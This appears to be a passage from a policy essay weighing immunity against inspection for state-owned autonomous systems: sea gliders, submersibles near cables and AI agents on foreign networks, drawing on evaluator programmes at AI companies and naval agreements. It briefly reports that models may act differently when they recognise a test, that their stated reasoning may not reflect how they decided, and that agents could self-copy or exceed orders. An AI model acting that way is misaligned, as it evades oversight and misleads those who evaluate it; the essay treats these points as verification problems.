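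An agent with the right text might also apply it badly. Maas and Olasunkanmi discuss experiments by the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis, who found that AI models could correctly describe how to identify customary international law but had not followed that method in reaching their own answers. An agent's written legal reasoning, however careful, is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its decision. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Scher and Thiergart discuss a similar idea, which they thought was probably feasible for the AI systems of 2024 after a few years of research but might be extremely difficult for more capable ones.

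Treaty-following would thus mean inspecting the agents rather than their missions. It would rely on attestation and behavioural tests, and share their weaknesses. It would be most credible for rules whose violation outsiders could notice. For example, a hospital can discover and report a break-in, even if it struggles to prove which government was responsible. A ban on using agents for secret research inside a government's own network would be much harder to check.

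### Evaluators inside AI companies

No government is known to have let a rival examine its AI agents in these ways. The closest trials have been at AI companies, which began giving outside evaluators much deeper access in 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, so it would show the evidence to evaluators, who would publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic kept the right to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic has no veto over publication, according to Boero's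 *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's review of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The review was close to managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

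METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and list the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The inspectors therefore learned much more than the public, who have to take METR's word for a good deal.

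METR disagreed with its host despite the redaction rights. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An inspector might not have been able to publish that view if the host could veto its report.

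OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing the company's internal alignment tests. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the programme appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the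 programme fell short of Altman's pledge.

One term of the OpenAI agreement would be worth copying in a treaty. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Readers can then judge whether a favourable report means the evaluators found nothing wrong or saw very little.

The evaluator Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model miss dangers that arise during development or internal use, and that safety also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures. By that reasoning, inspectors would need access to the laboratory that trained a drone's AI system as well as to the finished drone on the quay. Governments would find it harder to admit inspectors at that earlier stage.

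Redacting a report keeps secrets from its readers, but not from the evaluators, who have already seen them. Anthropic can accept this because METR does not build competing models. A government would expect a rival's inspectors to tell their own government whatever they saw, so it would probably insist on neutral inspectors, or on technical methods that show inspectors only the answer to an agreed question.

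Both companies also invited their evaluators, and neither was suspected of breaking a treaty. Even then, METR needed eleven weeks to reach an estimate it considered highly uncertain. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows 84 hours for a challenge inspection. In that time inspectors could count chips, compare hashes and interview some staff, but they could hardly establish how a government's agents would behave on a mission.

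## The arguments for immunity and for inspection, and rules between them

When a state cannot tell what a foreign system is doing, either that state or the system's owner must bear the risk. Under full immunity, the state that encounters the system has to leave it alone and hope it is harmless. Under a right of inspection, the owner may lose time, secrets or the system itself.

### Arguments for immunity

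The oldest argument for immunity is sovereign equality. If states are legal equals, none may board another's craft to judge its work. A right to inspect would also be unequal in practice, because only strong navies could use it far from home. BASIC's *China’s UUV seizure was about undersea dominance* (2016), a commentary from a security think tank, questions whether small drones deserve the same immunity as a large crewed ship and suggests that the law on torpedoes might suit them as well. Size is a weak objection, since a navy's smallest patrol boat has the same immunity as its largest destroyer. A better objection is that the coastal state is an equal too, so equality may explain why it can't take charge of another state's drone, but not why the owner may refuse to say whose drone it is.

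Reciprocity gives states with many systems abroad a practical reason to respect immunity, because each seizure invites another. But immunity would also protect their rivals' systems. BASIC warned that if other states adopted the American position, Russian or Chinese drones could trail American submarines, and the United States could do little about it without breaking the law. Until a state has many drones off other countries' coasts, it loses little by rejecting immunity, especially if it wants to keep foreign drones away. After the 2016 glider seizure, the retired Chinese admiral Yang Yi said, "If China needs to take it, we'll take it." BASIC thought China might be setting a precedent for keeping foreign drones away from its missile submarines.

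Immunity also protects secrets. An uncrewed craft may carry stored data and cryptographic keys, with nobody aboard to throw them overboard before capture. One reply is that the owner decides what to put aboard, and can encrypt the data or leave out the best sensors. *US Responds To Iran's Claim Of Seizing Underwater Drone* (Shrivastav, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used this argument to play down the loss of its submersible near Hormuz, although it did not confirm that this was the craft Iran had captured. Stone and Jeans point out that Washington had treated earlier losses of advanced drones to Iran as serious. Encryption also cannot hide the shape of a hull or the design of a motor.

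Finally, inspection can be a pretext for theft, since a navy that wants a rival's technology can say it is checking for explosives. BASIC's analyst first suspected that China wanted to copy the 2016 glider, but thought this much less likely after learning that it was a commercially available model. The analyst also doubted that the Chinese crew knew whether the Americans had added other components. A crew can therefore be honestly unsure what it has found and still hope to learn from it. A ban on all inspection would remove the pretext, but it would also prevent honest checks. Requiring witnesses and a time limit would make theft harder, though it could not prove that nobody had copied the data.

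### Escalation and the missing crew

Supporters of immunity also argue that it prevents fights. A seizure brings armed crews close together, and a misjudged move could start a wider conflict. However, research suggests that governments react much less strongly when they lose a machine than when they lose people.

In October 2015, Turkey shot down a Russian drone in Turkish airspace, and Russia did not visibly respond. A month later, Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether the presence of a crew explained this difference.

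He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams and gave them 30 minutes to plan a response to the same crisis. A fictional country had shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft flying over an American ally. Four teams learned that it was an unarmed Predator drone, and the other three learned that it was a plane whose four crew members had died. All three teams that lost a crew recommended military strikes. None of the drone teams did, and one agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." The drone teams preferred diplomatic protests, safer flight paths or a show of force.

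Seven teams is a very small sample. If three of the seven would have chosen strikes whatever they had lost, chance alone would have put exactly those three in the crewed group one time in 35. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose from five responses ranging from no action to a limited airstrike. They chose milder responses to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft, even when its pilot had been rescued, so deaths alone do not explain the difference.

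The 2019 loss of an American surveillance drone to Iran fits this pattern. The aircraft cost $130 million, but President Trump stressed that nobody was aboard, and the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than an airstrike.

The implications of these results for seizures at sea are less clear. The participants were all American and were responding to a shootdown. A captor can return a glider, which should make restraint easier, but can also read the glider's data. One officer said that after losing an extremely sensitive aircraft, the United States could send in special forces or bomb the wreckage. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses.

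An owner's restraint may also encourage seizures. In another wargame that Lin-Greenberg reports, participants were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone because they expected little retaliation. UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that having armed drones may also make leaders more willing to use force because it seems less risky. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk on Lin-Greenberg's later book, describes his prediction that conflicts will become more frequent but generally less intense.

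Seizing a system with no crew is less likely to start a war, which weakens one reason for immunity, but it is also more tempting, which strengthens another. On balance, this supports keeping the ban on seizure but enforcing it more gently. A navy should be able to demand compensation and the return of its glider, but it would be hard to justify shooting at sailors to recover one.

### Arguments for inspection

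A state's sovereignty is a strong argument for letting it inspect an uninvited foreign submersible in its harbour or a foreign program on a ministry's computers. The argument is weaker in the exclusive economic zone, where the coastal state has only limited rights. Valencia points out that India, Malaysia and Thailand, like Iran, restrict foreign military activities in their zones. These restrictions are disputed, and even if they were valid, they would justify telling a drone to leave more readily than inspecting it.

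A more distinctive problem is that uncrewed craft have no captain on board to explain what they are doing or take responsibility on the spot. Fletcher and colleagues ask how such craft could keep a proper look-out or help people in danger at sea, as the law requires of ships. The problem also affects peaceful government craft. On Lake Erie, an uncrewed research vessel belonging to NOAA, the American ocean and weather agency, collided with a pleasure boat. Schuler (2026) reports in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* that investigators found the vessel was hard to detect and lacked proper monitoring.

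Someone may still be in charge of a craft with nobody on board. Kei (2026) writes in *MASS Momentum* that autonomous shipping still relies on people, aboard or ashore. A foreign captain who could reach the person ashore would have less reason to open the craft. The problem remains when nobody ashore is watching or the link has failed.

Another argument against immunity is that autonomous systems can do harm quickly. A submersible can damage a cable, or an agent can copy itself to other computers, before diplomats have exchanged a message. This mainly supports stopping a system rather than inspecting it, because inspection is slow. Once a navy has moved the submersible away from the cable, it has time to ask the owner for an explanation before opening the casing.

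A government may also give an honest but wrong account of what its system is doing, because an autonomous system can exceed its orders. This makes official assurances less useful than they would be for a crewed ship. But inspectors may also be unable to predict the system's behaviour, even if they have its software, so a record of its recent actions would often be more useful than a copy of its program.

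The last argument is that autonomous craft are cheap enough for a state to send out more than its neighbours could follow. Lin-Greenberg puts the cost of a Predator at just over $4 million, compared with $17 million for a crewed plane that does similar work, and many sea drones are far cheaper. In July 2026 the U.S. Coast Guard reported several uncrewed operations near major West Coast ports that nobody had coordinated with local officials, according to MarineLink's *Coast Guard Issues Notice on Unmanned Vessels* (2026). But large numbers would also overwhelm inspectors, so checking a few craft of each type in port would be more practical than stopping every one at sea.

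### When a state would choose to intercept

A simple model shows how these arguments affect a state's incentives. It is illustrative, and all its numbers are invented. Suppose that intercepting a craft costs a state E, including the risk of retaliation, and that undetected harm would cost it L. If *p* is the chance that the craft will do this harm, and interception always prevents it, then interception saves *p* × L on average. The state will intercept when

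*p* > E/L

With E = 2 and L = 50, the threshold is 4 percent, so the state would intercept even if 19 out of 20 such craft were harmless.

| Change | Calculation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: no crew | 2/50 | 4% |
| A crew aboard makes interception more dangerous, so E is 10 | 10/50 | 20% |
| A 50 percent chance that the rival seizes a craft worth 8 in return | (2 + 0.5 × 8)/50 | 12% |
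| Notification lets the state post a guard ship, which cuts L to 20 | 2/20 | 10% |
| The state must pay the owner 5 in compensation | (2 + 5)/50 | 14% |

Reciprocity raises E only if the intercepting state has craft that its rival can reach. Compensation raises E even for a state with no fleet abroad, because it makes the state count the owner's loss as well as its own.

Marking and notification also change *p*. Suppose that 6 percent of craft are harmful, so the state in the example would intercept any of them. If 90 percent of harmless craft and 20 percent of harmful ones are marked and notified, the chance that a marked and notified craft is harmful falls to about 1.4 percent:

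(0.06 × 0.2) / (0.06 × 0.2 + 0.94 × 0.9) ≈ 0.014

The state would now leave marked craft alone. The chance that an unmarked craft is harmful rises to about 34 percent, so owners of unmarked craft have a good reason to join the scheme. But if harmful craft are as likely as harmless ones to carry marks, the chance for marked craft returns to 6 percent and the scheme achieves nothing.

The number of craft also matters in the model. Suppose a rival sends 100 craft, each with an independent 1 percent chance of causing harm. There is a 63 percent chance that at least one is harmful, but intercepting them all would cost 200 and prevent an expected loss of 50, so the state should let them pass. A reliable check of the whole batch in port would be worthwhile at any cost below 50.

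For a program on a government's own network, E is close to zero because an administrator can remove it without confronting anyone. This fits how readily governments take foreign malware apart. But if L is 1,000, the threshold is 0.2 percent, so a state that imagines a large enough L can justify almost any seizure. This is a good reason not to let the intercepting state judge the danger alone.

### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

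The United States and the Soviet Union made dangerous encounters between their navies less frequent without settling their legal disputes or opening their ships to inspection. In the 1960s their ships bumped each other, and their aircraft made mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber flew close to an American aircraft carrier several times, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's crew. The two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972.

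According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the agreement lets ships carry out surveillance, but they must keep a safe distance and not embarrass or endanger the ship they are watching. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects at the other side's ships or shine lights at their bridges. They must use recognised signals when manoeuvring close together. Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft, and reports incidents through naval attachés, the officers posted to its embassy. The two navies also meet every year to review what has happened.

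Within two years the number of incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year, according to Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012). Better relations may explain part of the fall. But nearly 150 American and Soviet warships were in the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incidents between them. The agreement did not stop deliberate confrontations, such as when Soviet warships bumped American ones in the Black Sea in 1988. Other countries still copied it, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists 12 NATO members that made such agreements. The American and Russian navies were still holding their annual review in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

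The agreement's terms need updating for drones because some, such as the rule against shining lights at a ship's bridge, assume a crew. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, published by War on the Rocks, the retired American submarine officer Thomas Shugart argues that the fighter's conduct would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. But new wording might not have prevented the incident, since the Russian pilot interfered deliberately.

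China and the United States have a similar arrangement, a 2014 memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air. War on the Rocks reports that under it, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without explicit consent, but that its definitions seem to exclude uncrewed warships. This was almost exactly the rule the United States needed when China took the glider two years later, but it probably did not cover the glider.

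Pedrozo, who later defended the glider's immunity, opposed a full incidents-at-sea agreement with China. He argued that it would flatter the Chinese navy and that the two countries' views of the law of the sea could not be reconciled. His best objection was that most of the harassment came from civilian agencies and fishing boats, which an agreement between navies would not cover. Such an agreement would also not cover drones that contractors operate for a navy.

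CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), a study from an American think tank, recommends extending the existing agreements to uncrewed craft. The United States would first make its own declaration, then negotiate with China. Both sides would avoid blinding a drone's navigation sensors or disrupting its control links, and would provide radio frequencies for contacting it where feasible. CNAS favours rules on what the other side can observe, such as markings, movements and broadcasts. It thinks verifying who owns a craft or whether it is operating autonomously is hard. It also thinks either government might set the rules aside in a serious crisis.

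### Three cases for testing the rules

The table applies five possible rules to three systems in peacetime. The glider belongs to a navy and is measuring water temperature on the high seas. The submersible has stopped beside another country's communications cable, 30 nautical miles from the coast. The agent is a program that sits in a foreign ministry's network and takes its instructions from a model on a server in the sender's capital.

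| Rule | Glider | Submersible | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Works well | Allows only watching and warning until there is an attack | Would protect a spy's program |
| Immunity for marked and notified systems | Protects announced surveys, but not secret ones | Leaves unannounced craft open to inspection | Protects only agents the host knows about |
| Duty to answer queries | Cheap when the glider surfaces | Useful if the owner answers quickly and honestly | A spy will not answer |
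| Temporary detention without copying | Rarely necessary | Removes the immediate danger | Unsuitable, since the host needs a copy as evidence |
| Neutral inspection | Practical only in port | Useful after someone has secured the craft | Useful for declared agents |

### Full immunity

The United States comes closest to supporting this rule, because its naval handbook treats all the Navy's uncrewed systems as immune. The rule suits the glider, which poses no threat and whose operator would lose a good deal from an inspection.

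The submersible is a harder case because it might be about to cut the cable or attach a listening device, or it might be doing harmless work. The manufacturer of the Dive-LD lists examining cables and pipelines among the craft's uses, according to The Hitavada's *‘Spoils of war’* (2026). Under full immunity, the coastal state could follow the submersible, warn its owner and put its own equipment near the cable, but it could use force only with a separate legal justification, such as self-defence. That restriction is a lot to ask of an island that depends on one cable, though it may be acceptable for a country with ten others.

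Full immunity for the agent would mean that a ministry could not examine or delete a program on its own computers. Governments rightly reject this rule in practice.

### Immunity only for marked and notified systems

In 2026, American safety agencies supported parts of this rule. Schuler reports that the National Transportation Safety Board called for new rules after the Lake Erie collision. The Coast Guard strongly recommended that operators notify port officials as early as practicable. Neither agency proposed the much larger change of removing immunity from craft without marks or notice. UNCLOS does not require advance notice of a voyage on the high seas.

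Navies would resist the notice requirement because it would reveal where they were surveying. A navy could still send out a secret glider, but it would have to accept that a finder might open it. That seems fair near another country's coast but excessive on the open ocean, where one glider harms nobody. An owner also should not lose all protection because a storm has scraped off a serial number. The finder should be allowed to examine the glider only enough to identify its owner.

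The rule would help most near the cable, where a coastal state could leave announced surveys alone and concentrate on unannounced submersibles. But a hostile government could announce a false survey. The notice should therefore name the cable and the dates, and the coastal state should be free to send a ship to watch.

An intelligence service will not announce its agent to the ministry it is spying on, so the agent would have no protection. A government could still obtain protection for known systems, as Estonia did for its servers in Luxembourg.

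### A duty to answer queries

Shugart proposes a way for governments to tell each other when a craft has "gone rogue", meaning that its operators no longer have effective control. This rule is the closest to the Incidents at Sea Agreement. A useful duty could require the owner to say only which government is responsible and whether it still controls the craft. The owner would not have to reveal the mission.

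A glider can answer by radio when it surfaces to send data. When it is submerged, the duty to answer would have to fall on an office ashore that is always staffed. This would cost the owner little, and in 2016 such an office could have confirmed what the *Bowditch* was already telling the Chinese crew by radio.

The coastal state could call the same office about the submersible. If the office answered immediately and ordered the craft to move away, most of the danger would be gone, even if the coastal state doubted the explanation. Silence would be a reason to do more, but how strong a reason depends on how reliably calls about harmless craft are answered. If half of those calls went unanswered, silence would be only weak evidence of a threat.

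The ministry's government could ask suspected senders whether the agent was theirs, but they would probably deny it or say nothing. A 1989 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union may be more useful. It told their armed forces to avoid interfering with each other's command and control networks in dangerous ways, according to the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area* (2016). A modern version could put some networks off limits to agents, although it would not stop ordinary espionage.

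### Temporary detention with prompt return

Under this rule, a state could hold a craft briefly to check for danger but could not copy its data. Valencia comes close to supporting such a rule by defending Iran's actions in the Saildrone dispute as the removal of a hazard. The United States denies that other states have this right over its craft.

The rule needs clear limits so that finders can't use it as an excuse for theft. For example, the finder could have to contact the likely owner before touching the craft, notify the owner immediately after taking it, and return it within 24 hours unless the check found explosives. The owner could send a witness or attend by video. A finder that missed the deadline would owe compensation.

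China would have failed this test in 2016, because it kept the glider for five days even though its owner was nearby. There would rarely be a reason to detain a working glider on the high seas.

The submersible is the strongest case for detention. Lifting it away from the cable prevents the harm, and an external examination may show whether it carries a cutter or explosives. Detention would still need a new agreement if the craft is an immune ship. The finder might copy the data despite the ban. Seals can show that someone has opened the casing but not what they read, so the owner would have to rely on encryption and assume that the finder had copied the data.

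The rule makes little sense for the agent. The sender has other copies, so it doesn't need this one back. The ministry must copy the agent to understand the attack and remove the agent from other computers. A better limit for software would forbid using any passwords found in the agent to enter the sender's network.

The rule also would not apply between enemies in wartime. Iran's foreign ministry called the captured Dive-LD legitimate spoils of war, and a peacetime promise to return drones would not have changed that. Cables, however, have legal protection even in wartime. *Naval warfare* (2026) reaffirms this protection and calls for respect for coastal states' security interests. The Global Initiative to Galvanize Political Commitment to International Humanitarian Law produced it through consultations among governments.

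### Inspection by a neutral body

A neutral body could examine a system and report only whether it broke an agreed rule. The online essay *Law-Following AI 3* proposes this for agreements between AI developers or states. Each side would let a neutral third party, bound by confidentiality, inspect its advanced agents and how they were developed. The aim is to check that the agents will follow the law while denying the other side a chance to spy. The author expects such an agreement to be imperfect but better than a promise nobody can check.

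China might prefer inspection by a neutral body to inspection by the United States. According to CNAS, China prefers multilateral to bilateral verification and worries that inspections give the stronger side an advantage. But it also tends to see trust as a condition for verification rather than a result of it, so a neutral body might have to wait until relations improved.

Sending an international team to inspect one glider on the high seas would probably cost more than the inspection was worth. The body could instead examine a sample of a navy's gliders in port, using managed access. Even these inspections would be hard to justify for harmless instruments unless the navy wanted to reassure its neighbours.

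A neutral team could inspect the submersible after the coastal state had sealed it and moved it away from the cable. The team would look for cutting or listening equipment and return everything else unread. This would deal with the main weakness of temporary detention, because the coastal state would no longer open the casing itself. The owner would still have to trust the coastal state until the team arrived, and would probably accept this only if the wait was no longer than a day or two.

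Neutral inspection of agents works best before deployment, when a government can declare them and keep their missions secret from its rivals. It would add much less after a ministry had found an undeclared agent on its own network. The ministry's experts would already have analyzed the program, and the neutral inspectors could at most confirm their findings. The inspectors would still need permission from the government that sent the agent to examine the model that gave the program its instructions.
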